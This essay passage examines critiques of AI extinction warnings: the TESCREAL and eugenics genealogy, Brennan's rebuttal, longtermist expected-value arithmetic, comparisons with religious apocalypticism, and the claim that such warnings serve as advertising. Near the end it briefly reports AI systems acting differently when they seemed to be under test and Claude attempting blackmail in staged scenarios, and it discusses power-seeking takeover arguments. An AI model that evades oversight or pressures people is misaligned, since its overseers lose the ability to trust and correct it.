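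It is less clear who counts as a "TESCREAList". Early in that article, Torres defines one as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, but later applies the word to anyone "linked to more than one" of the seven movements. Someone who reads LessWrong and gives to malaria charities on an effective altruist's advice meets the looser definition, even if they don't want to become posthuman or settle other planets. Gebru partly concedes this in the conversation with Torres. She says the "REAL" part of the acronym (Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism) "does not have to be transhumanist", though she thinks longtermists come close. She also sees a habit of maximising some quantity in all seven movements.

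### From Galton to AGI

The argument begins with the English scientist Francis Galton, who wrote in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that people inherit their abilities and that "judicious marriages" over several generations could produce a highly gifted race. He coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. His followers wanted people they judged fit to have more children and people they judged unfit to have fewer or none. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979; the University of Fribourg puts the number of victims at more than 20,000. Nazi Germany used the Californian programme as a template.

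The biologist Julian Huxley is the link between eugenics and transhumanism. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay claiming that the human species could "transcend itself", and he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. This part of the genealogy is well established, and the University of Fribourg's page also describes Huxley as an ardent eugenicist and the intellectual father of transhumanism.

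Gebru and Torres call modern transhumanism a second wave of eugenics. Galton's method of influencing who had children needed many generations, but genetic engineering and other new technologies might change people within a single generation. Supporters say individuals would choose their own enhancements, whereas governments imposed sterilisation. Philosophers call this voluntary approach "liberal eugenics", but Torres doubts it would stay liberal in practice.

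A transhumanist could reply that the old eugenics was evil because it was coercive, and that free choice removes the coercion. Gebru and Torres therefore also try to show that the eugenicists' habit of ranking people survived. They cite mailing-list messages from 1996 in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom had sent the same list a message claiming that Black people were less intelligent than white people. After Torres found it, Bostrom apologised for using a racial slur but, according to Torres, did not withdraw the claim. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom included among the existential risks "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children than more intelligent people.

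Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a system for scoring people by their expected long-term value. According to Globaia, candidates lost points for having an IQ of 100, the average, and work on poverty or climate change earned a low score, while work on AI earned the highest. This trial at one organisation reflects badly on whoever designed it, but it can't show what thousands of other effective altruists believe.

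The next link in the argument is between transhumanism and AGI. Ben Goertzel, who later wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, edited the first book on AGI with Cassio Pennachin in 2007, and his stated aim was "transhuman AGI". Shane Legg, who suggested the term "AGI", later co-founded DeepMind. Thiel gave Yudkowsky's institute more than $1.6 million and was an early investor in DeepMind. Open Philanthropy, the main effective altruist funder, granted OpenAI $30 million, and Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested $500 million in Anthropic when he was effective altruism's most famous donor.

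This is good evidence that people with these beliefs helped start the AGI companies, but weaker evidence about why the companies keep going. An investor can buy part of an AI company just to make money, and Torres agrees that Microsoft and Google want profits. Gebru and Torres claim, in the words of DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, that a framework rooted in eugenics "motivates much of this goal", but "much" is hard to measure. If every transhumanist left the industry, a company with a popular chatbot would still have reason to build a better one.

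### One source for hope and fear

Gebru and Torres call the AI utopia and the AI apocalypse "two sides of the same coin". Some people hope AGI will cure every disease and take humanity to the stars, and others fear it will kill everyone, but both groups imagine an enormously powerful machine. Torres says that accelerationists and "doomers" want much the same future, with digital minds, immortality and settlements in space, and differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everyone first. Marc Andreessen, an accelerationist, for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile.

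This helps explain why the same small circle produced both the companies and the warnings, which puzzles many outsiders. A person who believed that AGI could bring paradise, but could also go terribly wrong, had two reasons to want careful people to build it first. Gebru and Torres argue that this is convenient for the companies, which can call themselves "AI safety" organisations while releasing unsafe products and gathering power.

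Gebru and Torres take their own idea of safety from engineering. An engineer can test a bridge because everybody knows what a bridge is for. AGI has no agreed definition (Globaia quotes four, from OpenAI's charter to the standard textbook), and its makers want it to do any task in any circumstances. In their paper's abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that nobody can properly test such a system for safety. One of their examples is Galactica, a model that Meta said could summarise academic papers and solve maths problems, "and more". Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems with a defined purpose instead.

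That argument is perhaps the strongest in the paper, and it would be just as good if AGI researchers had no intellectual link to Galton. It also doesn't support the view that superintelligence would be harmless, because people shouldn't trust a machine that nobody can test.

### Torres on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Torres made a more personal accusation in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, arguing that the two men hide what they really want. Torres expects most readers to take the book's title to mean that nobody should ever build a superintelligence. But in a footnote to a 2024 report, MIRI wrote that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic", and that it wants humanity to build them once people know how to do so safely. Torres thinks an honest title would warn only against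 building superintelligence soon.

Torres then distinguishes two meanings of extinction. In "terminal extinction", the human species dies out. In "final extinction", it dies out and leaves no posthuman descendants. Torres believes that Yudkowsky and Soares care only about preventing final extinction, because they count posthumans as part of "humanity". If our species disappeared after creating digital successors, they would not regard humanity as extinct.

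The evidence is mostly remarks Yudkowsky has made in conversation. He told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that being replaced by a better organism didn't worry him, but that he was "concerned that the organism won't be better." He told Daniel Faggella, who openly favours replacing humans, that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and enjoyed life, though he added that people don't actually face this choice. On another occasion he pictured the happy future as "beings of light" living in a computer powered by the sun, and suggested that one might "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave the planet as a park. Torres calls this "digital eugenics" because the aim is to supersede humans, not just improve them.

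Part of this charge is fair. People who want a permanent ban on superintelligence and campaign alongside MIRI ought to know that MIRI wants to lift the ban one day. The remark about the park would also appall many readers of the book.

The claim that Yudkowsky's utopia would "eliminate" humans is weaker. In the same conversation he says he sees "the case for letting an existing person choose" eternal youth without any upgrade to the brain. He may also have meant that people would leave Earth or live on inside computers, not that anyone would kill them. Torres expects posthumans to push ordinary humans aside whatever anybody intends. That is possible, but it is Torres's forecast, not Yudkowsky's plan. The quotations are all Yudkowsky's, and Soares is included because of the book and the institute he runs.

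The distinction between terminal and final extinction also doesn't change the warning. The paper-clip machine would kill every human and leave no successor that anyone cares about, so it would cause extinction in both senses. Torres accepts that an uncontrollable superintelligence "would probably annihilate everyone on Earth by default", though they think nobody is close to building one. Torres disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether control is possible, citing Roman Yampolskiy, who compares a permanent guarantee of safety for a system that keeps rewriting itself to a perpetual-motion machine. Torres therefore wants a permanent ban, a stricter policy than MIRI's.

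### Brennan's reply

The fullest reply to Torres is Ozy Brennan's essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, in the magazine *Asterisk*. Brennan first grants that the acronym is useful. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths, yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant who heard the two parties argue would notice that both believe in elections, free speech and equality before the law. "Liberal democracy" is a good name for what the parties share, but it would be absurd to conclude that they have the same politics.

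Brennan objects that Torres treats these shared premises as a shared creed. An effective altruist can worry about AI without being interested in transhumanism or space, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven movements. Gebru and Torres acknowledge this in their paper, but Brennan thinks Torres often forgets it.

Much of Torres's case that the bundle is dangerous rests on thought experiments. Yudkowsky argued that it would be better for one person to be tortured for 50 years than for an unimaginably large number of people to each get a speck in the eye. Bostrom has argued that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh the certain deaths of many people alive now. Brennan answers that philosophers often invent repugnant cases to test their principles. For example, they ask whether to save one child or ten embryos from a fire, and nobody takes this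 as evidence that they intend harm.

Brennan admits that Rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of their philosophical conclusions, and that "there, of course, comes the danger". They call it "getting off the crazy train" when someone refuses to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion. Most of them refuse at some point, but few can give a principled reason for stopping where they do. Brennan's defence is that their record is mild. 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers charity, advises people against harmful jobs, and large funders divide their money between people alive today and future generations. The main counterexample is Bankman-Fried, whose enormous fraud, Brennan says, effective altruists universally condemned.

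Torres had addressed part of this defence in 2023, before Brennan's essay came out. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, they conceded that when they first raised concerns in 2021, nobody in these movements was calling for pre-emptive violence or for sacrificing actual people. Torres had worried that the ideas could justify such things to a true believer, and wrote that by 2023 this worry was "no longer hypothetical". Their main example was Yudkowsky's willingness to risk nuclear war to stop AGI.

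Brennan replies that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945, as NATO did when it armed Ukraine. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research too, perhaps a permanent one, and Brennan can't see how anyone would enforce it without some threat of force. This is a good point against Torres, but a weaker answer to a reader who dislikes both proposals.

Brennan ends by turning the charge of extremism on Torres, who has written that humanity should "slow down or completely halt further technological innovation" and has called for an end to economic growth. Brennan notes that for most of history only half of children lived to 15, compared with 96 per cent today, and asks what would happen to premature babies who depend on machines. Brennan allows that Torres may have put the point more strongly than they meant.

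The essay gives two accounts of what the quarrel is about. At one point Brennan says that Torres and the longtermists disagree about facts. On this account, anyone who believes AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, anyone who doesn't will worry more about climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Near the end, Brennan contradicts this by saying the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. The factual account fits the dispute over whether to fear AI. The utopian one fits the review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, where Torres accepts that most of the danger is real but hates the utopia they want. Brennan also concentrates on Torres, who has written far more on the subject than Gebru, and says almost nothing about the evidence on race and eugenics.

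### Counting only people alive today

Anybody can use arithmetic to check Brennan's claim that the philosophy hardly matters. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone, and that 8 billion people are alive. The expected number of deaths is 800 million, which is an average over the possibilities, since in reality either everyone dies or nobody does. A policy that cut the risk from 10 to 9 per cent would save 80 million lives in expectation. People can find that worthwhile without caring about the distant future.

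The chance doesn't need to be as high as 10 per cent either. Counting only people alive today, a policy that lowers the risk of extinction by 0.0125 percentage points, or one in 8,000, would save as many lives on average as a health programme that is certain to save a million people. So an ordinary person with no views about posthumans could reasonably support the policy if they believed that the risk was real and that the policy would reduce it by more than that, though both are disputed questions of fact.

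Suppose a project would lower the risk by one part in a billion billion, or 10<sup>-18</sup>. For the 8 billion people alive today, that is worth eight billionths of one life, which is too little to justify spending a penny. But Bostrom has estimated that the future could contain at least 10<sup>58</sup> people, most of them digital minds in computer simulations. If each of them counts as much as a living person, the same project saves 10<sup>40</sup> lives in expectation, and is a better use of the money than anything else, including ending poverty.

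| | Reduction in risk | People counted | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that cuts a 10% risk to 9% | 1 in 100 | 8 billion alive today | 80 million |
| Project with a tiny effect | 1 in a billion billion | 8 billion alive today | 0.000000008 |
| Project with a tiny effect | 1 in a billion billion | 10<sup>58</sup> possible future people | 10<sup>40</sup> |

The case for the tiny effect depends on a strong version of longtermism. It requires accepting that failing to create a happy person is a loss comparable to a death, that Bostrom's estimate is meaningful, and that people should follow expected values even when the probability is almost zero. Philosophers call such arguments "Pascal's mugging", after an imaginary mugger who promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over one's wallet. Brennan says longtermist philosophers mostly regard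 these arguments as paradoxes to solve rather than as advice.

Some people have taken them as advice. Gebru recalls that well over a decade ago someone came back from an effective altruism conference and told her that even a chance of "point 000000, whatever" made superintelligence the most important thing to work on, because so many people would live in the future. She thought this was ridiculous. Brennan says that no significant number of people reason this way now, and that those who worry about AI generally expect it well before 2100. One remembered conversation doesn't refute Brennan, but somebody did make the argument to Gebru, and her objection to it is a good one. The objection doesn't apply to someone like Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whose estimate of the risk is above 10 per cent.

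Longtermism matters more in deciding how much to sacrifice. If a war would remove the whole 10 per cent risk but would certainly kill a billion people, anyone who counts only people alive today should reject it, because it would kill more than the 800 million it would save in expectation. Anyone who also counts 10<sup>58</sup> future people should accept it, and would accept a war that killed 7 billion, provided the survivors could rebuild.

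This is why Torres finds one of Yudkowsky's answers so alarming. Asked how many people may die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky replied that there should be enough survivors "to form a viable reproductive population", since that would leave "a chance of reaching the stars someday". He regards extinction as close to certain if anyone builds AGI soon. On that assumption, almost any war with survivors would be better, even for someone who ignores the future, but Yudkowsky justified his answer by the chance of reaching the stars. People can fear AI without accepting longtermism, as Brennan says, but Torres is right that longtermism can change what a frightened person is prepared to do.

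### When an origin is a reason for doubt

Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. Galton, for example, developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression partly to study heredity, and he wanted to use his findings to breed better people. Researchers now use regression to measure racial bias in algorithms. They would be foolish to give it up because of Galton, since whether it works has nothing to do with him.

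A belief's origins do sometimes matter, though. A thermometer stuck at 37 degrees will show 37 whether or not the patient has a fever. Someone who learns that it is stuck should stop relying on it and find one that works, but they shouldn't conclude that the patient is ill. A belief is open to the same doubt when the process that produced it would have done so whether or not it was true.

Gebru and Torres's paper is about why people want to build AGI and whom the attempt hurts, and history is proper evidence for those questions. They do not argue that AI is harmless because Huxley was a eugenicist. If a movement inherited a habit of ranking people by intelligence, that is a good reason to check whether its members still do it. A reader commits the fallacy by treating this ancestry as a reply to the claim that a superintelligence would be hard to control.

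It is hard to see how eugenics could have produced that claim regardless of the facts. The same tradition produced Andreessen, who thinks the danger is small, and the younger Yudkowsky, who in the early 2000s expected his own institute to build a superintelligence by about 2010 and became frightened of the idea only later. Something other than ancestry must explain their different conclusions. Torres has rejected the whole worldview and still believes that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

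The belief that superintelligence is coming soon is more vulnerable to this argument. A person who longs for immortality, and who thinks only a superintelligence can provide it, has a motive to believe that one will arrive within their lifetime. Torres's own views follow this distinction fairly closely. Torres accepts that a superintelligence would be deadly but rejects the idea that anyone is close to building one. But having a motive to believe something doesn't prove that the motive caused the belief, and many people now expect powerful AI soon because they have watched the systems improve.

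Ancestry and membership also affect how much weight to give the number of people who are worried about AI. If an organisation scores people higher for working on AI, as the Centre for Effective Altruism did in its trial, it will fill up with people who think AI is important. Their agreement would then be weak evidence to an outsider, because the organisation selected them for it. The same goes for grants and jobs that only believers are likely to seek. An outsider who can't follow the technical argument should therefore give more weight to people who became worried without that encouragement, or to their own disadvantage.

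A forecaster's past predictions are a better guide to his reliability than the origins of his ideas. Torres reports that Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that the Singularity would come in 2021, and later moved the date to 2025. He also expected nanotechnology to kill everyone by 2010. Those failures are a good reason to distrust his dates. They are much weaker evidence against the claim in his book's title, which is about what would happen if someone built a superintelligence and gives no date.

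## The argument from religion: extinction talk as apocalyptic prophecy

Religious movements have also set dates for the end of the world and missed them. Scholars of religion and technology were comparing AI with such movements long before Klein and Taylor, or Gebru and Torres, took up the subject. But they first studied people who looked forward to superintelligence, and some of their findings don't apply to people who fear it.

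### Noble's history

The historian David Noble, in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), claimed that Western technology and Christianity had developed together for about a thousand years. He started with the ninth-century philosopher John Scotus Erigena, who taught that the "mechanical arts" could restore some of the likeness to God that humanity lost when Adam fell. Noble meant the connection "literally and historically", as Scialabba points out in *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*. He claimed that religious belief had shaped what engineers wanted, which goes further than calling an enthusiasm a religion because its followers are devoted.

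Noble's evidence is what scientists and engineers wrote and did. His modern cases are nuclear weapons, space flight, AI and genetic engineering. Stalder, reviewing *The Religion of Technology*, retells how the astronaut Buzz Aldrin asked for radio silence after landing on the moon and took communion from a small kit his pastor had given him. On AI, Noble quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who hoped to copy human minds into computers: "With enough dispersed copies, our permanent death would be unlikely."

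Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles’ “The Religion of Technology”* suggests that Noble has cause and effect backwards. On this view, people wanted better tools anyway, and in a Christian culture they had to show that true religion approved of such tools or risk being suspected of worldliness or even magic. Many of Noble's quotations would fit either explanation.

### Geraci, Singler and the apocalyptic pattern

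Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, made the comparison more exact in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), where he listed three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. Believers feel alienated from the world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies to live in it. In ancient texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, God has already ordained all this and will bring it about soon.

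Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, found the same pattern in popular books by Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. They see the body as the trouble with the present world, because it learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. In their account, evolution takes God's place and leads inevitably, through ever faster computers, to the Singularity. People then upload their minds into machines and live forever. Both men also expect to bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail.

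Most of this evidence comes from texts, but for his 2010 book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of the online world Second Life. In a survey of robotics enthusiasts, he found that 30 per cent had read at least one of the books he calls apocalyptic, though this doesn't show that they believed what they read. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed these claims before, and he accepts that Western robotics research mostly doesn't depend on them. He has good evidence that the ideas reached the public and, through Kurzweil's appearance before Congress, some politicians, but much less that they steer the research.

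Geraci described hope, while the anthropologist Beth Singler did more to bring fear into the comparison. She argued that anxiety lies at the root of both religious and AI apocalypticism, as Geraci and Robinson (2019) explain in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*. Besides studying texts, she attended a two-day transhumanist conference in Britain and followed discussions on LessWrong. In 2010, a user there had suggested that a future superintelligence might torment simulated copies of people who had known it was possible but hadn't helped to build it. Some users said this reminded them of Sunday school, and Yudkowsky banned the subject. The scenario does resemble hell, but it gives people a reason to build a superintelligence, which makes it an odd model for a warning against building one.

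More recent writers apply the pattern directly to extinction. Thelot compares the fear of superintelligence with Gog and Magog, the enemies whose arrival in Jewish thought leads to redemption by the messiah. In *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, Konstantinou attributes to the writer Adam Becker the view that doomers and utopians share an "eschatological faith" (a faith about the end of the world) in AI's godlike supremacy, and disagree only about whether the god will be kind.

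### How far an extinction warning fits

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a useful case because Yudkowsky once shared much of Moravec and Kurzweil's hope. The table compares the book's warning with the ancient texts and the optimists' views.

| | Jewish and Christian apocalyptic | Moravec and Kurzweil | Yudkowsky and Soares's warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies are slow, forgetful and mortal | Companies are racing to build something deadly |
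| The break in history | God defeats evil, soon | The Singularity, within decades | Superintelligence, soon, with no date |
| New bodies | Glorified, angelic ones | Machines or virtual bodies | None |
| Who is saved | The righteous | People who upload their minds, and the simulated dead | Nobody |
| Can people prevent it? | No, God has ordained it | No, evolution leads there | Yes, with a worldwide ban |

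The extinction warning closely resembles apocalyptic prophecy in how soon the break will come and how large it will be. But it includes no promise of salvation, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to kill believers, sceptics and programmers alike. Moynihan, in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, treats this as a difference in kind. He is a visiting researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and has written a history of the idea of human extinction. He argues that an apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, whereas extinction ends it and leaves nobody to care about right and wrong.

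The bottom row of the table matters just as much. A treaty would be pointless if God had fixed the outcome, but Yudkowsky and Soares want one modelled on nuclear arms control. Jonah is a closer biblical comparison. He announced that Nineveh would fall in forty days, but God spared the city because its people heeded the warning and repented. Amodei's remark that the AI train will not stop is closer to apocalyptic writing on this point than campaigners' demands to stop it.

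Critics can fairly reply that Yudkowsky's hope for a posthuman future, which Torres attacks, includes the new bodies and the heavenly world that his warning lacks. So the comparison with apocalyptic prophecy describes his whole outlook better than it describes his warning.

Late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham distinguished how God had actually chosen to act from everything that unlimited power would allow. Moynihan also compares this with the difference between an "aligned" superintelligence, whose goals match human interests, and an unaligned one, a likeness that Geraci's list leaves out. The comparison is a good reason to check whether the warning assumes something close to omnipotence.

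Konstantinou does find a flaw of roughly this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with almost any goal would seek power, and he accuses them of quietly turning "some power" into "as much power as possible". His own desire to cross the street doesn't compel him to conquer the city, he writes, even if that would make crossing slightly easier. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that conquering a city would take him far more effort than waiting for the traffic, while a superintelligence might find it easy. Whether it would be easy depends on what computers, factories and armies can do, not on the history of theology.

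### What a missed date shows

The American preacher William Miller predicted that Christ would return in 1844, and when that didn't happen, he was clearly wrong. Yudkowsky's record is harder to judge, because the missed dates that critics cite against him come from Torres, who is hostile to him, and because a date alone doesn't show how confident the forecaster was. Someone who gives an event a 30 per cent chance by 2010 has not made a mistake if it doesn't happen.

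Konstantinou quotes at length a 1998 statement in which Yudkowsky declared that his first allegiance was "to the Singularity, not humanity", and that if it came down to "Us or Them" he was with "Them". Yudkowsky also wrote that he didn't know what the Singularity would do with people, or whether it might take them apart for spare atoms. The passage predicts no date, but it supports the religious reading better than a missed date does, because in it Yudkowsky declares loyalty to something he admits he doesn't understand. He later reversed his view of whether to welcome the Singularity but kept his belief that it was coming, which is close to what Becker says about doomers and utopians.

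Miller's whole prophecy depended on a single event. Yudkowsky has made two claims, one about when superintelligence will arrive and one about what would follow, and only the first has been tested so far.

In *Engineering Prophecies* (2018), Geraci asks why anyone should believe the latest apocalyptic vision when none has yet come true. That skepticism is reasonable for promised paradises, because people would notice if one arrived, but it is less useful for extinction, since nobody would be left to record a correct prediction. Geraci also concedes that measured progress in hardware and software gives Moravec and Kurzweil a better basis for their predictions than a vision in the night, though he doubts that the trends can continue for long.

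Sceptics have also made forecasts that now look doubtful. In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the Singularity. According to Geraci, most contributors thought a computer could in principle equal the human brain, but almost all of them thought this was at least centuries away. In 2018 Geraci himself thought Moravec's future looked little closer than it had in the 1980s, and he pointed out that Kurzweil was working on software that suggested replies to emails. Four years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which reached 100 million monthly users in two months. Nobody has uploaded a mind, so that part of Moravec's forecast is no nearer, but few people would now say with much confidence that a computer equal to the human brain is centuries away.

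A prediction that only a catastrophe could confirm is still uncomfortable. Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, call AI a "millenarian project" because its ultimate goal, a machine equal to human intelligence, always seems to lie in the future. A predicted catastrophe can also keep moving further into the future. The best protection against this is to make claims about systems that already exist, as Yudkowsky and Soares do to some extent. Konstantinou lists cases in which AI systems behaved differently when they seemed to be under test, and in which Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail employees in staged scenarios. Tests like these could have come out the other way. They fall well short of proving that a superintelligence would cause extinction, but they give a sceptic something to examine besides the person making the prediction.

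### Replies to the charge of religion

Moynihan doesn't deny the inheritance, but he asks whether it makes all fears of extinction illegitimate and answers "Absolutely not." He draws on an older dispute between two German philosophers. In 1949 Karl Löwith argued that the modern idea of progress was only a disguised form of the Christian belief that history is heading towards salvation, and was therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that progress was a new idea. He said Christianity had taught people to expect an answer about where history was going, and when its own answer failed to arrive, they extended the idea of progress to supply one.

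Moynihan suspects that something similar happens with extinction. A sensible worry about a dangerous technology can grow into a theory of the destiny of the whole cosmos because people raised in a Christian culture want such a theory. He thinks he may have done this himself at the end of his own book. He advises keeping the worry but watching for signs that it is growing into a theory of this kind.

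*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers. It concedes that religious narratives may have led the philosopher Toby Ord, a leading effective altruist, to overrate the danger of AI relative to climate change, but still concludes that AI poses a very real risk. Its criticism of Ord is more useful than calling him a believer, because he could answer it by showing how he arrived at his estimates.

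Some scholars of religion dislike the charge too. Torres calls belief in a coming age of machine intelligence a "secular religion" in order to expose it. Suzanne van Geuns, in *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, objects that trying to rescue people who have been duped "usually obscures more than it reveals". She would instead use the term to find where people attribute miracles to a coming age.

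### The same inference applied to nuclear war and climate change

Sounding like the apocalypse does not make an extinction warning probably false. If it did, we could dismiss warnings about nuclear war, which Noble discussed in a chapter called "Armageddon", and about climate change, where Moynihan notes that opponents call the scientists fanatics. Yet an atomic bomb did destroy Hiroshima, and carbon dioxide does trap heat.

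Apocalyptic language is evidence against a warning only if people use it for a larger share of imaginary dangers than of real ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of 100 predicted catastrophes are real, and that people describe 90 per cent of both the real and the imaginary ones in apocalyptic terms. Then 18 of the 90 dangers described this way are real, which is 20 per cent, the same as before. If people used such language for only 60 per cent of the real dangers but 90 per cent of the imaginary ones, 12 out of 84 would be real, or about 14 per cent. That would justify somewhat more doubt, but not dismissal, and none of the scholars of religion has tried to measure the difference.

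A critic can fairly reply that the three cases differ. Physicists have tested nuclear weapons and scientists have measured global warming, but nobody has observed a superintelligence. Where the direct evidence is strong, a warning's resemblance to prophecy hardly matters. The case for extinction by AI relies much more on argument and judgement, so an inherited story has more room to influence it.

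Nuclear war and climate change also suggest that this influence is likely to show in claims that a danger will kill everyone. Both dangers are real, but it is much less certain that either would kill everyone, and people who speak of the end of the world often skip over the difference. The likeness to religion is therefore a better reason to question the step from "very dangerous" to "everyone dies" than to question whether AI is dangerous at all.

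## The argument from interest: warnings as advertising and distraction

A religious inheritance might explain why people find extinction warnings gripping, but critics who ask why a company would want people to hear them usually point to advertising and distraction instead. The advertising argument is that a machine that could end the world must be immensely powerful, so the warning helps its makers raise money. The distraction argument is that people watching for a future catastrophe pay less attention to what AI companies are doing now to workers, writers, privacy and the electricity supply.

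Critics often treat the advertising and distraction arguments as one. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), for example, claims that talk of extinction diverts regulators from the concentration of economic power and that the AI investment bubble amplifies the distraction. The two effects can combine. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* suggests that claims about superintelligence draw attention away from the financial results of the firms that make them, which would suit a firm with poor results. But advertising has to work on investors and customers, while distraction has to work on the public, journalists and legislators, so each argument needs its own evidence.

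### Criti-hype and the growth story

Lee Vinsel (2021), in *You're Doing It Wrong*, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims but calls what they describe terrible instead of wonderful. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects this to what the novelist and technology activist Cory Doctorow calls Mark Zuckerberg's "mind-control ray". Meta tells investors that it is astonishingly good at making people buy things, so a critic who warns that Meta controls people's minds is repeating the sales pitch. Vinsel wrote before ChatGPT existed, and his complaint was about critics, not companies that issue alarming warnings about themselves.

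In a 2023 article for *Scientific American*, Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar complaint about AI, asking readers to focus on real harm over "end-of-humanity hype". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites the article for the view that talk of speculative future abilities diverts attention from demonstrated harms and suits technology companies.

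O'Connell made the advertising claim most directly in The Irish Times in September 2026. He argued that a product powerful enough to wipe out humanity in the wrong hands is surely powerful enough to make its investors vastly richer in the right ones. He thinks apocalyptic ideas serve the industry's "abysmal hunger for investment capital".

Doctorow explains where such hunger comes from. His 2026 book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, takes its title from automation theory, in which a centaur is a person assisted by a machine and a reverse centaur is a person who serves one, such as a driver who takes orders from an algorithm. In an interview with Salon, he said that bubbles have rational causes. A share is a claim on future earnings, so investors pay much more for a growing company. Once a company has won most of the customers in its market, it can't grow much further, and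 if investors notice, its shares lose most of their value. Its executives become poorer, and it can no longer buy other companies with its own shares. It therefore needs a new story about growth.

The story Doctorow describes, though, is that AI will replace workers, not that it will kill them. An employer can estimate how much it would save on wages. It is much harder to see how a risk of extinction would make AI more valuable to that employer.

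If Doctorow is right, the charge of criti-hype also applies to some of the critics. A writer who warns that AI will make whole professions obsolete is repeating the claim that matters most to investors. O'Connell partly recognizes this when he says the threat of losing all our jobs to AI is very effective at keeping wages down, but he later lists whole fields of human work becoming obsolete among the technology's harms. Klein's warning of a "jobs apocalypse" has the same problem, though these warnings about jobs could still be true.

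### Looking for the effect on investors

If extinction warnings work as advertising, investors should hear about them when companies are raising money, and should invest more when the warnings are prominent.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence for this claim. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 could explain both the funding and the fear. Uuk isn't neutral, since he works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. But the order of events supports him. Microsoft announced its multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, before the letter, and Anthropic announced a $450 million funding round a week before the *Statement on AI Risk*.

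A critic could answer that Amazon's much larger investment in Anthropic came a few months after the statement, or that Altman had been talking about the end of the world since 2015, so investors had long known about the warnings. Both points are fair, but they make the claim very hard to test by looking at dates.

The later lull in talk of extinction is more informative. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes how extinction seemed to be all anyone in AI wanted to discuss in 2023, before people moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. Doctorow estimates that the AI bubble doubled from $700 billion to $1.4 trillion in about a year, which seems to have overlapped with the lull. His figures are rough, but investors evidently did not need a steady supply of extinction warnings to keep spending.

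Companies' statements to investors offer evidence for both sides. Anthropic's pitch in early 2023, as TechCrunch reported it, was that its future models could automate large parts of the economy and that the leading companies might soon be too far ahead for anyone to catch. This fits Doctorow's story about labour, and the parts that became public don't mention extinction. OpenAI, by contrast, advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation, because it might be hard to know what role money would play after AGI. That is a sensible legal warning, but it also makes the company sound like the most important one in history, and it is probably the critics' best example.

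The advertising theory also has to account for both claims in an extinction warning, that AI will be very powerful and that nobody will be able to control it. The first may appeal to investors, but the second makes the product harder to sell, because businesses don't want software that might resist being switched off. O'Connell's version of the pitch works because it assumes there are "right hands", but Yudkowsky and Soares deny that there are any. A seller would benefit from a milder warning, that AI is dangerous but the seller's own company is careful enough to build it.

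If companies were using that milder version, their executives would sound calmer in public than in private. The former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon says they do. In a statement quoted in TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, he denied that the warnings were "a marketing stunt" and said that many executives soften their language for the press but admit to fear in private. He meant this as evidence against the advertising theory, and it does count against the crude version, in which executives exaggerate a danger they don't believe in. But it fits the subtler version quite well, as well as the simpler explanation that executives don't want to seem irrational.

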